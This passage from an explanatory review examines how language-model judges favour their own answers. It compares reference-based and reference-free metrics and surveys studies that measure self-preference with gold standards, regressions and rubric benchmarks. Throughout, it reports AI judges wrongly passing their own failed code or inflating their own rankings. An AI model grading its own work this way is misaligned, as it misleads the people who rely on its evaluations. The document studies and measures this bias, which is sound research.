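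The improvements in the first row are small. For a stronger translation system, fluency on the same half went from 4.64 to 4.63 and accuracy from 95.8% to 96.2%, so the safer conclusion is that the edits did no harm there. BLEU still fell by 5.8 points, which a developer looking only at BLEU would have taken for a serious failure.

People wrote all of these references, so a metric can reward resemblance to a reference's style even when no model wrote it. When a model drafts the references, the metric rewards that model's habits, as probably happened when StalePO's translations came last on BLEU.

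### Learned similarity

Learned metrics are designed to compare meanings instead of words. BERTScore, an early one, uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects how the word is used in its context. It pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. "Weight" gets partial credit for matching "load", so the second answer about the beam would be penalized less. The false answer would probably still score well, since eight of its nine words also appear in the reference.

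BLEURT and COMET are also trained to predict the ratings that people give translations. They can learn to ignore differences in wording that raters don't mind, so *b* should be smaller than with word overlap. It is unlikely to be zero, because the numbers also encode formality and word choice. StalePO came last on COMET too.

### A judge that reads the reference

A language model can mark the second answer about the beam as matching the reference and the third as contradicting it. In Yan and colleagues' test, the best judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, was right 95.9% of the time, against 67% for Math-Verify. The judges' errors often came from differences in form. They tended to reject correct lists of values in a different order from the reference's, and correct but unsimplified formulas. GPT-4o judged 94.8% of numerical answers correctly, but only 87.1% of those with several values.

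A judge's instructions partly determine what it rewards in a longer answer. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, instructs its judge to assess how well an essay agrees with the model solution, focusing on correctness, completeness and legal reasoning. An essay that argues well for a different but defensible result could lose marks for disagreeing. *Inject or Navigate?* (2026), which uses questions about legal documents, also has its judge pick the answer closer to the reference. But its instructions emphasize details such as exact numbers, dates and party names, and tell the judge not to prefer longer or more confident answers. If the judge follows these instructions, style can influence its choice much less.

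Judges don't always follow the reference they receive. *Judging Against the Reference* replaced correct references with wrong ones and measured whether 13 judges still graded answers by the reference. With random wrong references for science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at this task fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Judges were especially likely to reject answers that matched the wrong reference, because those answers conflicted with the judges' own knowledge.

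GPT-4o's behaviour limits the damage from a bad reference, but only by replacing the reference with the judge's own answer, so the scores are still influenced by a model. A judge like GPT-5 follows the reference more closely, including its mistakes, so the reference matters more.

A reference can also shift a judge's scores whether or not the answers resemble it. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five judges score answers from 1 to 5, with and without a reference labelled 5. Adding the reference changed between 35% and 49% of the scores, and the new scores generally agreed more closely with people's. When the reference was labelled from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give scores near that label.

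The label may have anchored the judge's scores, but the experiment can't isolate its effect, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote a different, deliberately worse reference for each lower score. Anchoring that shifted every candidate's score equally also wouldn't favour any of them. The safest conclusion is that a judge's score of 4 means little unless we know which reference the judge was given.

### Does it matter who wrote the reference?

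Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, compared human and model references. Experts helped them write 160 business and finance questions with answers. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark whose references GPT-4 had written. Fifteen of those 40 references were wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3. The researchers corrected them by hand.

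Six models answered all 200 questions, and analysts with finance degrees marked the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then marked the same answers under three conditions: without a reference, with a reference they had written themselves, and with a human reference. The table shows the agreement between GPT-4o and the analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa, when GPT-4o graded one answer at a time. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

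| GPT-4o's own answer to the question | No reference | Its own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Incorrect | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

On questions that GPT-4o got wrong, its own reference was useless because it graded other models' answers against its own mistake. The human reference helped a great deal. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, agreed with the analysts better when given good references than GPT-4o did when given unchecked references written by a model.

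Krumdick and colleagues also tried references that GPT-4o had written and people had confirmed as correct, which is the closest test of human-verified references. The gap between human and model references shrank. They conclude that correctness matters more than authorship, and that checking a model's references is enough.

This is good evidence about accuracy, but it doesn't show whether checked references are neutral. A judge can agree well with people overall and still be too generous to one candidate. On average, the judges wrongly passed their own incorrect answers more often than other models' incorrect answers, whichever kind of reference they had. Compared with having no reference, human references narrowed this gap and the judge's own references widened it.

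Some of that self-preference may come from shared errors rather than style. If a model makes the same mistake in its answer and in its reference, the two match and the judge marks the answer correct. Checking the references would remove these cases but not a preference for familiar phrasing. Krumdick and colleagues left the effect of checked references on bias to future work. Their questions were also designed to have clear right answers, so phrasing had little chance to affect the judgments.

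Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, saw no significant self-enhancement, their term for a judge favouring its own output, and credited this to the reference answers they gave the judges. They used Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-70B as both candidates and judges, on 100 questions from each of three data sets, and took the reference answers from the data sets themselves.

They made that observation in their discussion, though, and report no separate test of it. Their agreement figures are mixed. On one set of trivia questions, agreement between Llama's marks and people's marks (kappa) was 0.69 for Llama's own answers, 0.93 for GPT-3.5's and 0.87 for Mistral's. Kappa doesn't show whether Llama marked its own answers too high or too low. The majority vote of the three judges put Llama's accuracy at 85%, below the 88% that people gave it, so the panel as a whole did not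 overrate Llama.

The two studies are compatible. Badshah and Sajjad's judges didn't write the references they used, and references from an outside source also reduced self-preference in *No Free Labels*. A test with a hundred questions per data set could easily miss the small gap that remained. Neither study supports letting a model judge answers against references it wrote.

### Why dropping the references doesn't remove the bias

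A builder could drop references that bring in a model's style and have the judge rate answers directly, but this makes judges less accurate. In Yan and colleagues' test, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9% without references, and nearly all the other judges lost between 5 and 19 points.

It also leaves a bias in place. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that a metric without references amounts to using one text generator to evaluate another. For an input *x*, a generator gives each possible output *y* a score and looks for the output with the highest one. A reference-free metric *M* also gives each output a score, *M*(*x*, *y*), so it has a favourite output too:

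favourite = the *y* that maximises *M*(*x*, *y*).

The closer a candidate is to the model inside the metric, the closer its outputs should be to the output that the metric scores highest. But a reference-based metric *M*(*x*, *y*, *r*) also depends on a reference *r* that the candidate never sees, so the candidate can't work out the highest-scoring output from the input alone.

This argument doesn't prove a bias by itself. A perfect judge would also score one output highest, the best answer, and it would be harmless for candidates to come to resemble it. The bias depends on the judge's flaws, and the paper's experiments show how serious those flaws can be.

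The metric Prism-src scores a translation by the probability a translation model assigns to it. The German word *Kater* means both "tomcat" and "hangover". For a sentence about a man who isn't ill but has a bad hangover, the correct human translation scored −1.6. A version in which he has "one powerful cat" scored better, at −0.4. All but one of the German-to-English systems in a 2019 competition scored higher on Prism-src than the human translations did.

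Deutsch and colleagues also searched for the translations that Prism-src rated highest. These scored higher than every competing system on Prism-src but were only average on BLEURT. No people rated them, so the evidence that they were mediocre is indirect. COMET-QE, a reference-free metric trained on human ratings, was less biased against human translations, which suggests that the bias depends on how a metric is trained and isn't inevitable without references. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, found signs that metrics for summaries and dialogue rely on word overlap, length and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text.

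Today's judges are far more capable than these metrics and wouldn't confuse "hangover" with "cat". But without a reference, a judge can still only apply its own standard for a good answer. A fixed baseline answer doesn't change this, because the judge still has to choose the better of the two answers by that standard.

### Which tasks leave room for style?

Prose style can't affect the score when a program scores only the content of the final answer, as with calculations, multiple-choice questions and code with good tests. Short factual questions are nearly as safe when a judge scores them, because a date or a name has hardly any style. Labelling tasks are less safe than they look, because a candidate can gain by sharing the reference writer's habits, as the parsers did.

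Scoring translations and summaries against a reference can easily reward resemblance, especially when the score measures word overlap, because the source largely fixes their content but not their wording. The problem is greatest for business advice, engineering designs and legal essays, since their content can vary too. If an answer leaves out a risk that the reference mentions, the judge has to decide whether the candidate missed something important or sensibly chose to write about something else, and can't determine this from the reference alone.

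## How can self-preference be told apart from correct judgment?

A judge that picks its own answers may be right. If a strong model compares its answers with a weak model's and picks its own 90% of the time, it may be biased, or its answers may be better in 90% of the pairs. Bias and quality both raise the win rate that a judge gives itself, so a high win rate alone doesn't establish bias.

In one of the first reports of self-preference, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues compared the win rates that human and model judges gave six models. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. But the judges also favoured some other models, and the researchers concluded that they could not determine from their data whether self-preference existed.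 A controlled test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, and they saw no easy way to do that.

Later researchers have tried to separate bias from quality by subtracting an independent verdict, using questions with checkable answers, fitting a regression, and comparing answers of nearly equal quality.

### A high win rate without bias

In a hypothetical example, Judge X and Judge Y each compare 100 of their own answers with a rival's. Each pair also has a gold standard, a verdict researchers treat as correct, on which answer is better.

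| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the judge picks its own answer | 70 | 50 |
| Pairs in which the gold standard picks the judge's answer | 72 | 40 |
| Difference | −2 | +10 |

X gave its own answers slightly fewer wins than the 72 they deserved, while Y gave its own answers ten too many. The raw win rate is misleading here because it makes X look biased and Y look fair.

### Subtracting a gold verdict

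The last row of the table is the DBG score, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Beyond the Surface*:

DBG = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the gold standard gives them.

The score comes from a simple model of choice. Let *δ* be the quality of the judge's answer minus the quality of the rival's, and let *b* be the bonus that the judge gives its own answer. The function *σ* turns a gap into a probability of winning, with *σ*(0) = 50%. Then

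DBG = average of [*σ*(*δ* + *b*) − *σ*(*δ*)].

If the bonus is zero, the two terms are equal and the score is zero, however good the judge's answers are. This assumes that the judge has no bias for or against the rival and that the gold standard has no bias.

Chen, Wang and colleagues used the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as their gold standard, and mostly tested judges from other model families. One of these judges, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like Judge X. On AlpacaEval, a set of general user requests, it gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B. Llama gave Qwen 50.0% and the gold panel gave it 54.5%, so Qwen did not overrate itself, even though it rated itself higher than Llama did. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, gave itself 93.0% against the same rival, close to the panel's 92.4%. Another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B,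 did overrate itself. It gave itself 53.8% and the panel gave it 49.0%, which changed the winner.

The size of a DBG score is harder to interpret than its sign. A bonus of *b* = 0.5 raises the win rate from 50% to 62% when the two answers are equally good, but only from 95% to 97% when the judge's answer is much better (*δ* = 3). QwQ's score of 0.6 points is therefore weak evidence that QwQ is a fair judge, because a bonus has little effect on the score when the win rate is as high as 92.4%.

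Guessing can also look like bias. A judge that picks winners at random gives itself 50% of the wins. If its answers deserve 8%, its DBG score is the difference, 42 points, even though it doesn't favour its own answers. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points, against 2.1 for the 14B version, and Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models favour themselves less. But guessing could also explain the smaller model's score.

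Errors in the gold standard cause a similar problem for strong judges. Suppose a judge's answers deserve to win 90% of the time and the gold verdict is wrong at random in a fifth of the pairs. The gold win rate is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, so a perfect judge appears to overrate its own answers by 16 points. The real panel agreed with people on 74 of 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. Some of the disagreements were surely matters of taste, and the panel gave the larger model a win rate of 66%, close to the 63% people gave it. Still, a DBG score of two or three points is too small to interpret with a gold standard like this.

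### Questions with checkable answers

A program can supply a much better gold standard if the questions have definite answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. To separate justified from unjustified self-preference, the researchers kept only the pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, and calculated two rates:

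legitimate share = P(own answer is correct | judge picks its own answer)

harmful rate = P(judge picks its own answer | own answer is wrong)

The bar means "given that". Suppose Judge X's 100 pairs were of this kind, and it picked its own answer in 63 of the 72 pairs where that answer was correct and in 7 of the 28 where it was wrong. The legitimate share is then 63/70, or 90%, and the harmful rate is 7/28, or 25%.

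These numbers also expose a weakness in the DBG score. X claimed 7 wins that it hadn't earned and missed 9 that it had, so its score was 7 − 9 = −2. In general, if *a* is the share of pairs in which the judge's answer is better, *h* is the harmful rate and *l* is the rate at which the judge picks its own better answers,

DBG = (1 − *a*) × *h* − *a* × (1 − *l*).

A score near zero can therefore hide errors in both directions.

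Much of the self-preference that Chen, Wei and colleagues measured was legitimate. Models that solved more problems were more accurate judges, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.90 across tasks. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, that answer was the correct one about 97% of the time.

The same model had a harmful rate of 86% on the same problems. Both figures can be true because the model was rarely wrong when its rival was right, but when it was, it usually preferred its own answer. A benchmark that used this model as a judge would rank it correctly against most models, but would still fail to credit some rivals for correct answers to problems the judge got wrong.

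However, the 86% probably overstates the problem, because it is an average over seven rivals that counts each one equally. Qwen's harmful rate was 100% against each of five weaker models, which can't have solved many problems that Qwen got wrong. The rate was 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small.

Checkable answers make the gold standard reliable, but relying on them excludes pairs in which both answers are correct, where a preference for familiar style would have the most influence. It also excludes the open-ended questions for which benchmarks most need model judges. Chen, Wei and colleagues expect the same patterns on those questions, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

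### Self-preference or a hard question?

A judge that got a question wrong is badly placed to grade it. It may pick its own wrong answer because it is guessing, or because it makes the same mistake again and would accept that mistake from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, kept the correct rival answer, and asked the judge again:

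self-preference = average of [*s*(own, rival) − *s*(other, rival)].

*s* is the probability that the judge picks the wrong answer over the rival's. If Judge X also picks other models' wrong answers 25% of the time, its seven unearned wins come from poor judgment, not self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier experiments, including those of both Chen teams, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The tiny Qwen model was indeed choosing at random. On AlpacaEval, it picked its own worse answers 49.8% of the time and other models' worse answers just as often.

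The control also reverses the apparent effect of size in this family. The extra preference for a judge's own worse answers was about zero for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 9 percentage points for the 14B version and 12 points for the 32B version. This undermines the idea that a builder can avoid self-preference by choosing a bigger judge. The larger models don't necessarily distort a ranking more, though, since they also have fewer worse answers to favour.

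According to Roytburg and colleagues, poor judgment on hard questions accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. This average understates what remains for some judges, because judges that disfavour themselves count as reductions in self-preference of more than 100% and offset those that still favour themselves. On MATH500, the average reduction was 99%, yet Qwen2.5-72B still picked its own wrong answers 20 points more often than other models' wrong answers, though that figure comes from only 20 cases. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the remainder was 19 points for the same model (50 cases) and 23 points for Llama-3.3-70B (58 cases).

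However, Llama-3.3-70B showed no self-preference on MATH500, and GPT-4 picked its own worse news summaries about 20 points less often than it picked other models' worse summaries. So strong models can favour their own wrong answers, but this depends on the model and the task.

The control can also remove too much. If the replacement answers come from the judge's own model family or are written in a similar style, the judge's preference for that style raises both probabilities and cancels out in the subtraction. This isn't self-preference in the narrow sense, but it would still distort a benchmark. On open-ended tasks, models labeled which answers were worse, so a judge that reasonably disagreed with those labels appears to have made an error.

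### Fitting a regression

Checkable questions can't measure a preference for one model's essays or summaries. For those, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people's ratings as the gold standard and fitted a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors adds to a score. In simplified form, their equation is

judge's score = *α* + *β* × human score + *γ* × self + *λ* × family + error.

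"Self" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. "Family" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it. The constant *α* allows for differences in leniency between judges, and *β* measures how closely the judge follows people's ratings. Self-preference is *γ*, the extra score a judge gives its own answer compared with an equally good one from an unrelated model, and *λ* is family preference. If *α* is 0, *β* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.25, an answer that people rate at 0.5 gets 0.65 from the judge that wrote it and 0.40 from the same judge if an unrelated model wrote it.

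The method uses *α* to separate general leniency from self-preference. If a judge adds 0.1 to every score, *α* rises and *γ* stays the same.

Nine models answered 596 prompts and then rated all the answers on six qualities, such as helpfulness and completeness. Three trained people also rated each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B rated its own lower than their quality warranted, especially for faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small but could affect the order of the top models, because their scores were so close. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

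The human ratings are the weak point. The three raters gave the same rating 81% of the time, but mostly because nearly all the answers were good. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.28.

Noise in the human ratings biases the estimates of self-preference as well as making them less precise. A regression gives less weight to a noisy measure of quality, so part of the real difference in quality ends up in the other terms. If GPT-4o's answers really are better than average and the human ratings capture only half of that advantage, some of the rest will look like self-preference when GPT-4o is the judge. Similarly, a weak model will seem biased against its own answers. The strongest judges did show positive self-preference and one of the weakest showed negative self-preference, so noise may explain part of the result.

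Spiliopoulou and colleagues found much the same pattern when they replaced the human ratings with average ratings from models outside the judge's family, allowed for answer length, or removed the weakest models. These checks make it unlikely that a few odd human ratings produced the result, but they don't rule out a difference in taste between people and models. If GPT-4o rates lists with headings higher than people do and also writes more of them, the equation will measure that difference in taste as self-preference.

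### Comparing answers of nearly equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues tried to remove quality differences before the judging began. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval requests. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers to the same request as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

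Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. PIR is the share of pairs in which it picked its own answer both times. Null-PIR is a baseline from pairs of other models' answers, with one answer as the target, and it gives the share in which the judge picked the target both times. The score is

self-preference = PIR − Null-PIR.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a score of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, −0.229. Eight of the models favoured themselves, nine disfavoured themselves and three were close to neutral.

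Some of these models were poor judges in general. Yang and colleagues also gave them pairs of answers with a gap of at least 2.5 points, and seven of the twenty models picked the better answer less than 80% of the time. Of the other 13, which were capable judges, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly disfavoured themselves and three did neither.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The baseline, Null-PIR, counts each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target. If the judge picks the same answer in both orders, exactly one of these counts is a success, whichever answer it prefers. Null-PIR is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. A judge that likes and writes long answers will have a high PIR, and the baseline won't correct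 for it. The subtraction does correct for judges that change their verdict when the order changes.

The pairs may not be equally good, either. The two models that scored the answers differed by 0.54 points on average, over twice the margin for calling two answers equal, and the rank correlation between their scores was 0.66. Three human experts grouped a set of deliberately difficult answers by quality, and their groupings matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs. That is respectable, but the remaining errors may be biased. When a strong model and a weak one get the same noisy score, the strong model's answer was probably scored too low and the weak model's too high, so the strong model's answer is more likely to be better. A strong judge that correctly picks the better answer will therefore seem to favour itself. This effect can't explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative score,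 which makes that score one of the more convincing results.

The same paper reports that structured scoring reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. The judge picked the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), and the majority decided the winner. The researchers tested this on only four models, all with high self-preference. LongCat's self-preference score fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was less than 20%. Structured scoring may be worth trying with a badly biased judge, but these results are weak evidence that it would reduce self-preference by a third in most judges.

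### When the gold standard shares the judge's taste

A model's verdict can't reveal a bias that it shares with the judge. Suppose that all leading models like a certain polished style more than people do:

judge's score = quality + shared taste + self-preference

gold score = quality + shared taste

When a judge and the gold panel share a preference for some style, subtracting the panel's scores from the judge's cancels that preference and leaves only self-preference. The shared preference still affects the benchmark, where it helps every candidate that writes in that style. Taking the gold panel from other developers, as Chen, Wang and colleagues did, removes bias toward one model family but not a preference that the families have in common. Such preferences probably exist, since *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that models favour low-perplexity text more than people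 do, whether or not the models wrote it.

The same limit applies to designs that compare judges with one another. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) holds an answer fixed and compares the rank given by the model that wrote it with the ranks given by outside judges. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) has every judge on a panel assess the same pairs, so it can adjust its estimate of family preference for answer quality without needing a gold score for every answer. Both designs can show that one judge differs from the others, but not that all of them are wrong in the same way.

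Statistics alone can't separate self-preference from correct judgment. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) models the errors that judges share with a gold standard, but has to assume that a single common factor produces them, which the paper describes as untestable. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) concludes that a judge's own data can't determine how large its bias on individual items is, so the size of the correction comes from what the researchers assumed beforehand. Bias toward the first or second position is an exception, because swapping the answers reveals it directly.

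People's ratings can reveal a preference that models share, but only to the extent that people agree with one another and rate enough answers. The ratings also have to cover the models the benchmark compares. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a correction that works for one model's answers may not work as well for another's. For example, checking GPT-4o's verdicts on Llama's answers doesn't show how accurate GPT-4o is when it grades its own.

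## How large is self-preference in recent models, and does it change results?

Recent models usually favour their own answers when they act as judges, but the size of this bias varies widely, and some judges underrate their own answers. Whether the bias changes a ranking depends on how close the candidates' scores are and where the favoured model already ranks.

### How often judges pass their own failures

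Many newer benchmarks use rubrics, lists of separate criteria that a judge marks as met or not met. This leaves less room for taste than choosing the better of two answers, so it might also leave less room for self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with 12 models from five families. Each model answered the same questions and then judged all the answers, including its own.

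Programs can check the criteria in two of their three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as not using commas. The researchers turned 5,685 tests from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, into criteria, so the judge had to predict whether the code would pass each test.

Their measure covers only the criteria that an answer really failed:

ratio = share of its own failures that a judge wrongly passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes

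The bottom figure is an average over models from outside the judge's family. A judge that is equally lenient with everyone has a ratio of 1. These are the results for five of the judges on LiveCodeBench:

| Judge | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
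| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because GPT-5 is very good at finding faults in other models' code. If it had wrongly passed 10% of their failures, and its rate for its own failures had still been 36 percentage points higher, the ratio would have been 4.6. The ratio can also rank judges misleadingly. GPT-oss has a far higher ratio than Maverick, even though the gap between its two rates is smaller, at 17 points compared with Maverick's 20.

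The factor of 20 has only a small effect on GPT-5's score because GPT-5 failed just 337 tests. It wrongly passed itself on 128 of them, which adds 2.3 percentage points to its pass rate. At the 1.9% rate, an unrelated model with 1,000 failures would gain 0.3 points. GPT-5's true pass rate was 94.2% and the runner-up's was 90.0%, so GPT-5 would have come first without the extra points.

A strong model's mistakes are also harder for any judge to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. Each figure is imprecise because it comes from fewer than 250 tests, but all three are well above 1. GPT-5 favours its own code, though probably by less than the headline ratio suggests.

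On IFEval the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, but its 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53 because GPT-5 failed only 32 instructions, 7 of which it wrongly passed as judge.

The researchers also used IFEval to compare rubrics with other ways of judging, leaving out GPT-5 and the Claude models to save money. Judges favoured their own answers much more when choosing between two answers than when marking each one against a rubric's criteria. Giving each answer a single overall score produced about as much self-preference as using a rubric. Replacing pairwise comparisons with a rubric should therefore reduce self-preference somewhat, but replacing overall scores with one may not.

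### Medical answers without an answer key

The third benchmark, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by people. Some criteria concern facts and others matters such as tone, so no program can mark them. Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models from different families (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 235B) as the gold standard. The results therefore show how far a judge departs from other models rather than from physicians.

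Self-preference, measured as a ratio, was much weaker here. GPT-5 again had the highest ratio, at 1.54, with rates of 8.3% for its own answers and 5.4% for unrelated models' answers. Five judges had ratios below 1, and Maverick's was the lowest at 0.71.

When models from a judge's own family vote on the standard, their votes can hide some of the judge's bias. After the researchers removed each judge's family from the vote, measured bias rose from 1.00 to 1.26 for GPT-oss and from 1.54 to 1.67 for GPT-5, but hardly changed for the other judges.

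Pombal and colleagues also measured the effect on overall scores, out of 100. They took the difference between a judge's score for a model and the standard's score, then subtracted the judge's average difference to allow for general leniency. Gemma 3 4B gave itself a bonus of 10.9 points and GPT-5 gave itself 4.6. Five of the 12 judges gave themselves less than the standard did, so the paper's description of a clear pattern of judges favouring themselves is too strong.

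Adding these differences to the standard's scores gives the ranking that each judge would produce alone. When Gemma 3 4B is the judge, it rises from tenth place to fifth and GPT-5 falls from first to fourth. When GPT-5 is the judge, it stays first and its lead grows from 8 points to 14.

Some of the 10.9 points come from poor judgment. Six other judges also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 3 to 5 points, and Gemma 3 4B underrated GPT-5 by 12.5 points. A judge that misses differences in quality gives models more similar scores, which helps weak models and hurts strong ones.

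GPT-5's bonus is hard to interpret for the opposite reason: the standard may underrate GPT-5, in which case some of the 4.6 points are deserved. Both Claude judges also rated GPT-5 above the standard, by 1.0 and 1.9 points, while Gemma 3 27B and Maverick, which had two of the five votes, rated it well below. Physicians' marks could settle whether the standard is too low.

Some kinds of criteria produced more self-preference than others. In a regression on 400 of the conversations, the effect was largest for criteria about communication, where the extra odds of a judge overrating its own answer were 6.5 times as high as for criteria with no theme. The interval runs from about 1.1 to 38, so only the direction is reliable. The factor was about 2 for both emergency referrals and global health, and 1.08 for negative criteria, which describe a fault such as being too wordy. The length of a criterion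 made no clear difference.

### What a committee of five changed

On the two benchmarks with checkable criteria, Pombal and colleagues also tested a committee made up of the largest judge from each model family, with GPT-5 as the GPT judge. For code, the ratio for GPT-5's answers fell from 20.2 with GPT-5 as the only judge to 4.2 with the committee, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, the committee was at least as accurate as its members, but none of the reductions in self-preference was statistically clear.

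The remaining 4.2 may not be favouritism. The committee's ratio was only 0.41 for Gemma 3 27B's code and 0.48 for Maverick's, even though both models, like GPT-5, had a vote. A likelier explanation is that weaker models make more obvious mistakes. Even if the subtlety of GPT-5's mistakes explained the whole 4.2, GPT-5's own ratio would still be almost five times the committee's, which roughly fits the comparison on tests that two models both failed.

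Voting can't remove errors that the judges share. Even on tests that every model had failed, the five judges agreed more than expected by chance, so they sometimes passed the same faulty code.

In the paper's regression across 2,497 possible committees, those with more accurate members had higher average self-preference ratios, probably because GPT-5 judged code most accurately and also had the highest ratio. This result does not support the paper's claim that accurate members are the main reason committees reduce self-preference.

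### Eight models rank one another's medical answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* covers newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. All eight answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then read the eight answers to a question, in random order and with the models' names removed, scored them from 0 to 5 on five criteria, and ranked them from best to worst. Including the additional tests described below, the researchers collected 13,760 judgments in total.

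Their main measure is rank bias:

rank bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

Rank bias is the number of places higher a model ranks its own answer than outside judges do on average. The average rank bias was +1.22 places. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, with biases from +0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

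Two other measures gave quite different results. Score bias is the same comparison in points on the 0–5 scale, and the win rate is the share of rival answers that a judge ranked below its own. The average ranks in this table are calculated from the published win rates and rank biases.

| Judge | Own answer's rank from outside judges | Own answer's rank from itself | Rank bias | Score bias | Win rate |
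|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Terra marks strictly, so its scores for its own answers look modest even though its rankings look biased toward them. For example, outside judges might give its answer 4.4 and a rival's 4.5, while Terra gives its own 3.6 and the rival's 3.0. Terra has lowered its own score by 0.8 points but the rival's by 1.5, which puts its own answer ahead. This would affect a benchmark that averages raw scores from several judges differently from one that averages ranks.

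Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but outside judges also ranked its answers first overall, so the high percentage doesn't by itself show extreme bias. Its rank bias of +0.97 doesn't prove bias either. That figure is almost the maximum, because outside judges placed its answers at 2.0 on average, which left room to rise by only one place. If Opus's answer really is the best, every mistake outside judges make about its rank pushes it down from first place, and an accurate judge would show a rank bias of about +1.

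Errors can also inflate the figure for the weakest models, because a judge that ranks at random will place its own bad answer in the middle on average. Neither explanation works for Sol, which placed its own answers at 1.7 while outside judges placed them at 4.7, close to the middle of the list. Unless Sol is right and the other judges share a mistake, this is strong evidence of self-preference.

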